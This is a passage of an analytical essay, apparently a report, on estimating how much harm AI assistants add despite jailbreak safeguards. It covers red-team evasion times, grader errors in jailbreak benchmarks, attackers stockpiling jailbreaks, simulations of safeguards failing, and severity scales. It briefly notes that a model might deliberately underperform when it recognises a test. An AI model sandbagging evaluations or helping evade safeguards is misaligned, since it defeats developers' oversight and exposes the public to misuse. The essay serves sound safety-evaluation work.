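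When successes are rare, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on how many there are. At a success rate of 5%, a trial would need nearly 900 people in each group to measure the ratio of the groups' success rates to within a factor of 1.5. If half the people in each group succeeded, 75 per group would be enough to measure it to within a factor of 1.4. Researchers with a fixed budget can therefore learn more by also measuring an earlier step that about half the participants complete, but they then have to argue that help with that step reflects help with the whole task.

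Another way to narrow the range is to pool several tasks. This reduced Hong and colleagues' range from 11-fold to about 3.5-fold, but their pooled figure describes a typical task rather than the whole workflow.

### Past the end of the trial

An interval around a fitted curve reflects the uncertainty in the formula's constants, but not the possibility that the formula is wrong. The reliability chapter of the NIST handbook says that engineers often use models to project far beyond their data, so they should always test the model. In one of its examples, ten units with six failures provide too little data to choose between an exponential and a Weibull curve.

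An analyst can show this uncertainty by reporting several families of curves side by side. Suppose that in the running example we know only the probability of success at ten weeks, which is 1.0% without the assistant and 4.4% with it. The three families below all pass through both points and plateau at 20%. The safeguards make each useful week take 2.5 weeks, as they did for Ann.

| Family | Unaided weeks that one week with the assistant is worth | Uplift without safeguards | Uplift with safeguards | Uplift with safeguards, if attackers persist for 40 weeks |
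|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull with a falling hazard (k = 0.6) | 13.4 | $1.5 billion | $0.73 billion | $1.44 billion |
| Exponential | 4.75 | $1.5 billion | $0.41 billion | $1.12 billion |
| Gamma with two ordered steps | 2.4 | $1.5 billion | $0 | $0 |

The first two dollar columns assume that attackers persist for ten weeks on average. The families produce almost identical estimates of uplift without safeguards, because most attackers stop near the part of the curve that the data cover, but very different estimates with safeguards. If progress requires two ordered steps, the same two heights imply that the assistant saves much less time, so Ann's delay cancels the whole benefit. The true uplift would be slightly above zero, because attackers could still use the assistant where it refuses least.

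Averaging the three rows would hide this disagreement. With a threshold of $1 billion, the developer can release the assistant under all three families if attackers persist for ten weeks, but under only one if they persist for 40 weeks. The report should state this disagreement and what evidence would settle it. At four weeks, the unsafeguarded curves are at 2.7%, 1.9% and 1.0%. Distinguishing the highest from the lowest would take a trial of several hundred people, or a smaller one that records how many steps each person completes.

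### Volunteers and attackers

More data of the same kind can't correct for differences between testers and attackers. Kaur makes this point about harmful requests, arguing that a clean result on one set puts no upper limit on harm from a different set unless the analyst has a reason to think the two are alike. Likewise, a clean result with testers puts no upper limit on harm from attackers unless there is a reason to think the two groups are alike.

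Researchers can adjust for any difference they have recorded between volunteers and attackers. Suppose volunteers with scientific training succeed 20% of the time and the others 2% of the time. If half the volunteers have training, the trial's overall success rate is 11%. If only one attacker in ten has training, the adjusted success rate for attackers is 3.8%.

Other differences between volunteers and attackers, such as willingness to break the law or years of obsession with the goal, won't appear in any trial. The analyst can ask experts how much these might raise or lower the success rate, and include their answer as another uncertain input. Leaving it out means assuming, with complete confidence, that volunteers and attackers perform equally well.

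### Errors that no interval shows

The intervals above all take the recorded results as correct. A grader who decides whether an answer would help an attacker can make mistakes in both directions. If the true success rate is α, the rate that the evaluator records is on average

recorded rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the grader accepts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses these rates to show how the same grader can make two equally safe systems look different. In its example, attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time, and the grader grades 80% of each system's answers correctly. The recorded success rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on the two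 systems.

False positives matter most when successes are rare. If 1% of attempts succeed, and a grader accepts 90% of the successes and 2% of the failures, the recorded rate is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the recorded successes are false. More attempts only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. To correct the rate, experts can recheck a sample of answers from each system, estimate both error rates and solve the formula for α.

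Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a much larger discrepancy. They tested one kind of attack on 150 combinations of request and model. A grader that only looked for phrases of refusal counted 144 successes (96.0%). A language model that also judged whether the answers were specific and convincing counted four (2.7%). Nobody had checked the second grader's accuracy either, but the researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only restated the request.

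False positives are more likely to affect the result when testers can submit many answers. In the version of the test that Clymer and colleagues chose, testers can submit an answer every five minutes. If the grader wrongly accepts 1% of useless answers, a tester who submits 100 of them over a little more than eight hours has a 63% chance of at least one false success. The evasion time would then look far too short, whereas a grader who misses real successes makes it look too long.

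A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how much effort produced it. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 responses allowed per request, and another scored 31% with only one. A method that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time. A curve with effort on the horizontal axis would place the two scores at different points, making it clear that they are not directly comparable.

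The requests can also be wrong. In another published test, Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about politics and found that answering one would clearly break the policy in question, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. When a test includes harmless requests, safeguards look weak for not blocking them. Kaur recommends collecting real attack traffic to compare test requests against, since no large public collection seems to exist. A developer could start with the conversations its own monitoring has flagged, although these leave out the attackers it missed.

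Poorly motivated testers make safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues worry that contractors will get bored and stop looking for new attacks, so the developer in their example drops those who do much worse than the rest. Kaur suggests also testing the red team on a system known to be weak, as a positive control. If a team breaks weak systems 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, its failure to break a new system lowers the odds that the system is weak by a factor of nine. If boredom reduces the first figure to 20%, the same failure lowers the odds by only 11%. Kaur says developers often have a system they know is weak but almost never report how their testers did against it.

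Evaluators can also fail to bring out everything a model can do, which makes the unsafeguarded curve too low. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case, partly because better interfaces and added tools could make the same models more useful to novices. A model might deliberately underperform when it recognises a test. The evaluator should try several ways of prompting and equipping the model, and report how much the best one improved on the first.

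The developer may test one version and release another. A new system prompt, a looser filter or a different output setting can change the result even if the model stays the same. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments on an older model, changing the output settings mostly left the success rate of single tries near 20% but greatly changed how often at least one of 49 tries succeeded. Developers should record the exact configuration they tested and repeat part of the test on the one they release.

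Poor motivation, untapped ability and a weaker released version all make the assistant look safer than it is. An analyst therefore can't expect these errors to cancel out and should correct for each one or widen the range upwards.

### Carrying the uncertainty through to harm

The uplift in the running example is the product of four inputs: five attempts a year, $10 billion of damage per success, a 1.0% average chance of success without the assistant, and the 82% by which the safeguarded assistant raises that chance. Suppose there is a 90% probability that each input's true value is within a factor of 3 of the analyst's estimate, that each input has a log-normal distribution, and that the errors are independent.

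When inputs multiply, their logarithms add, and so do the variances of those logarithms. Each logarithm has a standard deviation of ln(3)/1.645, or 0.668. Adding four of them doubles the standard deviation, σ, to 1.336, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3², or 9. The largest values also raise the mean of a log-normal distribution above its median, by a factor of exp(σ²/2), which is 2.4 here.

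The median uplift is therefore $0.41 billion, with a 90% interval from $0.05 billion to $3.7 billion, and the mean is $1.0 billion. Clymer and colleagues define their threshold by expected harm, which is the mean. A developer who multiplied the four best guesses would think the assistant was well below a $1 billion threshold, when its mean uplift is right at the threshold. The probability that the uplift exceeds $1 billion is 25%.

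Real inputs rarely fit a formula this simple, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then calculates the median, the mean, the interval and the share of results above the threshold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends this approach and uses it to produce statements such as "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". Estimating the mean takes many draws when the distribution is this skewed. In the example, the estimate would typically be off by about 22% with 100 draws and by about 2% with 10,000.

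The constants of a curve have to be sampled jointly, because a high plateau may fit the data only if the curve rises slowly. An expert's answers should also be sampled jointly, since someone who overestimates the number of attempts may overestimate the damage too. If all four errors in the example were perfectly correlated, the product would be uncertain by a factor of 81 instead of 9, and the mean would be about 35 times the median.

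The ratio of harm with the assistant to harm without it is much less uncertain than the difference, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out in the ratio. In the example, the safeguarded assistant multiplies harm by 1.82, with a 90% interval from 1.27 to 3.45. The top of that interval is 2.7 times the bottom, compared with 81 times for the interval on the uplift in dollars. Respondents to GovAI's worm survey also agreed much more closely on ratios than on amounts.

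A developer should therefore report the ratio as well as the difference. The ratio can't settle a decision on its own, because whether doubling a risk is acceptable may depend on how large the risk was to begin with. The number of attempts and the damage cancel out of the ratio only if the assistant doesn't change either.

### Finding the input that moves the decision

Changing one input at a time is the simplest way to find out which inputs matter. This table shows the uplift with safeguards when each input is one-third or three times its value in the running example. The uplift is zero where the safeguarded curve would fall below the baseline.

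| Input | Value in the example | Uplift at a third | Uplift at three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 5 | $0.14 billion | $1.23 billion |
| Damage per success | $10 billion | $0.14 billion | $1.23 billion |
| Plateau of all the curves | 20% | $0.14 billion | $1.23 billion |
| Mean persistence | 10 weeks | $0.15 billion | $0.94 billion |
| Time constant of the baseline curve | 190 weeks | $0 | $0.74 billion |
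| Time constant of the unsafeguarded curve | 40 weeks | $1.81 billion | $0 |
| Evasion time per useful week | 1.5 weeks | $0.93 billion | $0 |

The speed of the unsafeguarded curve has the largest effect on the uplift and can raise it well above $1 billion. The evasion time alone cannot, even if the red team's result is three times too high. A developer that can fund only one more study should therefore choose an uplift trial over more red-teaming.

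In practice, the inputs will have different ranges. If the developer knows the damage to within a factor of 1.5 but the persistence only to within a factor of 5, it should use those ranges instead. Changing one input at a time also misses combinations, such as long persistence with a short evasion time. The analyst can look for these by splitting the Monte Carlo results at the threshold and seeing which inputs differ most between the two groups.

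### How cautious to be

Clymer and colleagues handle much of the uncertainty by making cautious assumptions. One reason to do this is that underestimating the risk could lead to deaths, while overestimating it might only delay a product. Another is that an upper limit on attackers' ability is often easier to defend than an estimate of it. Clymer and colleagues describe ways to make their safety case less cautious, but most require more work from threat experts.

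But cautious assumptions multiply. If the analyst sets each of the four inputs at the top of its 90% interval, the estimated uplift is 81 times the median, or $33 billion a year. The true uplift has about a one in 2,000 chance of being higher. The $33 billion estimate is useless for judging the safeguards, because even the unprotected assistant adds only $1.5 billion on best estimates. If the developer improved the safeguards enough to remove 90% of the remaining uplift, the estimate would still be $3.3 billion and the assistant would still fail the test. Clymer and colleagues warn about this "crying wolf" problem. If every assistant fails the test, developers and regulators will learn to ignore it.

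It also isn't always obvious which assumption is cautious. Assuming that attackers are very capable without AI raises the baseline and so lowers the uplift, even though the assumption may sound prudent. In the table above, a baseline curve that rises three times as fast removes the uplift.

For most inputs, it is better to use a best estimate with a range that reflects the actual uncertainty, carry the ranges through the calculation, and apply caution once, when making the decision. Kaur's rule for that decision is that if a wrong release would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to L. If L is 10 and "unsafe" means an uplift above $1 billion, the probability of such an uplift has to be at most about 9%. In the running example it is 25%, so the developer should wait.

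Cautious assumptions still make sense where nobody can give a credible range, such as for how much of its ability a jailbroken assistant keeps. The developer can also calculate the result twice, once with cautious assumptions and once with best estimates. If the cautious result is below the threshold, the developer can release the assistant without settling which assumptions are right. If only the best estimate is below it, readers can see that the decision depends on how cautious they want to be.

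### Confidence in the argument itself

The 25% figure assumes that the model is right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares asking whether the model is right to asking how often a weather forecaster's predictions come true. If the developer is 90% confident in the model and has no idea what the uplift would be if the model is wrong, the probability that the uplift exceeds $1 billion could be anywhere from 23% to 33%.

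Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this kind of confidence for part of a safety case about cyberattacks, using a method called Assurance 2.0. The part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Whether one multiplies the confidence in each component or adds up the doubts, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. If confidence in each component were 95%, multiplying would give only 70% confidence in the conclusion.

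They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in a judgement about future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. The low total is still informative, even though a critic could reasonably conclude that nobody should believe the numbers. A reader who finds each of seven claims convincing may not notice how much doubt remains about all seven together.

Barrett and colleagues' stronger argument is that the process improves the safety case. Reviewers, including some from outside the company, list specific reasons each claim might be false. The developer then ranks these doubts by how likely they are to be correct, how much they would lower confidence in the conclusion, and how much work they would take to resolve. This is useful even if the probabilities are rough.

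Stating the uncertainty also encourages developers to make claims they can support. In the running example, if the model is right, the developer can be only 75% confident that the uplift is below $1 billion, but 99% confident that it is below $10 billion. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can increase that confidence. If either argument would be enough on its own, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. This figure assumes the arguments are independent, and two that rely on the same red team's results are not.

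## Updating the estimate after release

Evasion times measured before release go out of date as more people look for jailbreaks and share them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a jailbreak that got cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on which FAR.AI's automated search found nothing.

Developers also keep changing their models and safeguards. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Davies found that capability scores explain only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance, and he credits improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its stricter classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and that it will keep refining the classifier to reduce these false alarms. Each refinement could make evasion easier or harder, so the developer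 has to test again.

### Techniques held in reserve

Attackers may also know techniques they haven't used yet. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 blog post, models an attacker who has found a strong jailbreak and can use it now or save it for a more capable model. Waiting is risky because someone else may find and report the jailbreak, the developer may improve its classifiers, or the technique may not work on later models.

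The model has two parameters. The half-life h is the number of months after which the jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working. The doubling time τ is how many months model capability takes to double. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of using it after Δ months is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the probability that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. The expected value is highest at

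Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

or at zero if this is negative. The post sets τ at 4.3 months, which is roughly how long METR finds that the length of task models can complete takes to double. At that pace, waiting pays only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
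| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

The last row uses an estimate, cited in the post, that secret software flaws survive for a median of about five years. This row is the least believable because it also extends the capability trend for almost seven years.

The result depends heavily on how the value of misuse grows. In the post's model, each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value. If each doubling instead doubled the value, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would always gain by waiting longer. If the value levelled off, the attacker would use the jailbreak sooner. The model also assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers strengthen safeguards when they discover new attacks. According to the post, some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be stockpiling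 jailbreaks, but it contains no data on this or on half-lives.

A novice with less than $30,000 probably has no stockpile of unused jailbreaks, but could benefit if a group that has one starts selling or sharing its techniques. Monitoring can't detect a jailbreak that nobody is using, so the developer needs to know what would happen if its safeguards suddenly stopped working.

### If the safeguards fail overnight

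Clymer and colleagues answer this with a "what-if" simulation.

1. The computer draws a random start time for each attempt.
2. The analyst picks a day J on which a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone. From then on, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards.
3. Until day J, each attempt follows the safeguarded curve from its own start time.
4. On day J, the computer finds the point on the unsafeguarded curve that has the same height as the attacker's progress so far. The attempt continues from that point.
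5. The computer weights each attempt by how long attackers persist, adds up the expected successes for each day, and converts them into harm per year. It repeats the simulation many times and averages the results.

If an attempt started on day t₀, the matching point s in step 4 satisfies

p_pre(s) = p_post(J − t₀)

and the probability of having succeeded by a later day t is

p(t) = p_pre(s + t − J)

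In the running example, an attacker who, like Ann, needs six hours of evasion per request has a 1.9% probability of success after ten weeks, the same as after four weeks with an assistant without safeguards. If the safeguards fail after ten weeks, six more weeks raise the attacker's probability of success to 4.4%, the ten-week value on the curve without safeguards.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, annual risk levels off after many months if the safeguards keep working. Once the jailbreak appears, the risk climbs quickly and crosses the threshold three months later. They conclude that a developer who responds within one month is fast enough.

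Step 4 of the pseudo-code in the paper's appendix contains a mistake. It adds the attacker's progress at the moment of failure to p_pre(s + t − J). But p_pre is cumulative and already includes that progress, so the code counts it twice. For the attacker described above, it would give 6.3% instead of 4.4%. For someone who had worked for 100 weeks before the failure and 52 weeks after it, it would give 30.6%, although the plateau is 20%. The corrected step returns p_pre(s + t − J) alone.

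The code also doesn't handle attempts that begin after the failure, so it would look up the safeguarded curve at a negative time. These attempts should follow the unsafeguarded curve from the time they begin.

### How long the developer has

The three-month figure also depends on when the simulation counts a success. The pseudo-code multiplies an attempt's probability of success by the probability that the attacker's willingness runs out on a given day. Someone who succeeds in week 3 but would have kept trying until week 20 therefore counts as a success in week 20. This doesn't affect the long-run average, but it makes risk appear to rise more slowly after a failure.

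The table shows the effect in the running example, with Ann's safeguards, attackers who persist for ten weeks on average, and a threshold of $1 billion a year. Each figure is the uplift that would accumulate over a year if the rate at that moment stayed constant.

| Weeks since the failure | Success counted when the attacker would have stopped | Success counted when it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | $0.41 billion | $0.41 billion |
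| Just after | $0.41 billion | $1.77 billion |
| 4 | $0.84 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 8 | $1.10 billion | $1.60 billion |
| 26 | $1.46 billion | $1.51 billion |

By the first method, the uplift crosses the threshold after 6.2 weeks, so a one-month response is fast enough. By the second, it crosses immediately, because every attacker starts working 2.5 times as fast on the day the safeguards fail. The second method is better for setting a deadline, because the harm occurs when the attack succeeds.

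If the code behind the published plot had the same problems as the printed version, double counting would make the three-month figure too low and late counting would make it too high, so the net effect isn't clear.

A route with several steps in order gives the developer more time. Suppose the five-step group from the discussion of curve fitting uses an assistant whose safeguards make every step take 2.5 times as long. If attackers persist for ten weeks on average, there are 1.9 successes per 1,000 attempts. When the safeguards fail, that rises immediately to 4.8, because the few people on the last step speed up. It reaches about 9 after a month and eventually 31, as people on the earlier steps reach the last one. Most of the added risk arrives after the one-month deadline, even when each success is counted on the day it happens.

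That protection disappears if an attacker needs only days to cause harm. If every duration in the running example were in days instead of weeks, the uplift would cross the threshold after 6.2 days, even by the more lenient method. By day 30 it would reach 98% of the uplift from an assistant with no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. The developer's main protection would then be to keep the risk low even if the safeguards failed, for instance by limiting who can use the model.

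A developer must also state whether its threshold applies to the current annualised rate of expected harm or to the year's total. In the running example, a failure that lasts one month adds about $0.1 billion to the year's expected harm, even though the rate during that month is well above $1 billion a year. Clymer and colleagues plot the annualised rate, which is the stricter choice here. They also assume the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers.

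### From a threshold to a response

Clymer and colleagues turn these estimates into a procedure.

1. The developer sets a risk threshold and releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below it.
2. Testing continues after release, possibly through a bounty, and testers may spend months on it.
3. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards within a month.
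4. If that isn't possible, the developer restricts access.

The deadline also affects the release decision. The safety case requires risk to stay below the threshold for at least a month after a sudden failure of the safeguards. The developer shouldn't release the assistant yet if it needs a month to respond and the simulation shows risk crossing the threshold in two weeks.

That month has to include the time it takes to notice the failure. If a jailbreak circulates for three weeks before anyone reports it, the developer has about ten days left to fix it. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and suggest that developers practise their response before release.

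Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for everyone after the US government imposed export controls on June 12, 2026, because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. By June 30 it had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and access returned the next day. A developer therefore seems able to produce a fix within a month, at least for one narrow technique. But the order came from the government, so the case doesn't show whether a developer would cut off paying customers because its risk estimate had exceeded a threshold.

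A developer can't restrict access to a model after publishing its weights. People can copy the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it. The what-if simulation for such a model should assume that the safeguards fail soon after release and never recover.

Quick repairs may also discourage attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who chooses how much to invest before the attacker does. In one comparison, letting the defender invest in faster repair cut the expected time that a system stayed compromised from 0.79 to 0.30 model time units. The defender's total cost fell from 6.57 to 4.10, including the extra spending on repair. Attackers also invested less, because each success lasted less time. The paper recommends reading the mean compromise time alongside the whole distribution, since a low mean can hide a few very long failures.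 For a route that takes months, those long failures matter most.

### When to fit again

Repeating the whole analysis after every report would be impractical, and most new evidence affects only one or two inputs.

| New evidence | What to re-estimate |
|---|---|
| A tester finds a reusable jailbreak, or someone posts one | Evasion cost curve |
| The developer changes a classifier, a ban rule or its identity checks | Evasion cost curve |
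| The model gets an upgrade, new tools or a better interface | Unsafeguarded curve and rate of useful requests |
| Another company releases a model that helps with the same route | Baseline curve |
| A step that doesn't involve AI gets easier or harder | All the time-cost curves |
| Police or incident reports reveal more attempts, or longer ones | Number of attempts and willingness-to-pay distribution |
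| The developer opens access to more people | Number of attempts, and the kind of attacker |

For the last row, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a simpler adjustment, multiplying the harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for open weights.

The developer can work out in advance which test results would push the estimate over the threshold. In the running example, the uplift reaches $1 billion a year if the evasion time falls from six hours per request to about 1 hour 40 minutes, or if attackers can get a lasting universal jailbreak with about 120 hours of work. The developer needs time to respond, so it should act well before testers reach either figure.

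Updating the baseline can lower a product's measured uplift even as the world becomes more dangerous. If a competitor released an assistant that answered everything, attackers in the running example could cause $2.0 billion of expected harm a year without using the first developer's product, and that product's uplift would fall from $0.41 billion to zero. Two developers with equally weak safeguards could each report no uplift by including the other's product in the baseline. An analyst should therefore also report the total expected harm, and the uplift compared with a world in which none of these assistants is available.

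### Scoring a jailbreak instead

A developer who has just received a report of a jailbreak may need to decide what to do within hours, too soon for a new curve. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which scores a jailbreak on four measures:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
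- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the final level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or is more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

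The baseline for capability gain changes with the available tools. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe just before then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Like uplift, the capability gain score also falls when a competitor releases a poorly protected model.

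The four measures correspond roughly to parts of the time-cost calculation. Capability gain reflects the gap between the baseline and what the jailbroken assistant makes possible, breadth reflects how much of the route the jailbreak covers, and the other two reflect the time it takes to obtain and use the jailbreak. The scale adds them as points, so a one-point increase always has the same effect on the total, but on the curves the effect of a change depends on the route and on how long attackers persist. In the running example, if someone posts a universal jailbreak that takes one working day to find, and nobody patches it, the uplift rises from $0.41 billion to about $1.46 billion a year. The same post would make no difference if all the attackers gave up within a day.

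The scale is much easier to use. A reviewer can score a jailbreak without knowing how many attackers there are or how long they persist, and the level helps a developer decide which report to handle first. The scale doesn't show whether total risk is above a threshold, or whether the developer has a day or a month to respond. A time-cost model can be used to estimate both, but its inputs may be badly wrong. A developer could use the model in advance to set a response deadline for each severity level, then use the scale to sort reports as they arrive.

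People can disagree about the scores. If, as Anthropic holds, the jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension gave no more help than other public models, it would score little or no capability gain. A government that gave more weight to what the technique might make possible next could score it higher, but they would at least be disagreeing about one defined measure.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft version for the whole industry from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The draft scores four similar measures from zero to three and groups them into severity and likelihood. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the final rating. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the system before then.

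### Use in real release decisions

No developer or regulator appears to have published a release decision based on a time-cost curve. AISI helped write the example safety case, but presents it as one possible path for developers and doesn't describe any real release that followed it. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's return relies on the new classifier's block rate, comparisons with other models, and testing by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The account gives no estimate of how much time attackers would lose or how much harm would result.

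Existing policies contain parts of the procedure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a count by METR in which nine of 12 published safety policies set conditions for halting deployment, and nine specify how often to evaluate models. But few of the thresholds could serve as the limit in a time-cost calculation. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no number. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

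*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates expected harm under different release conditions, but says that the calculation uses illustrative inputs and doesn't determine release decisions.

California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition doesn't include an acceptable probability per year for harm of that size, so a developer who wanted to base a release decision on a time-cost curve would have to choose one itself.
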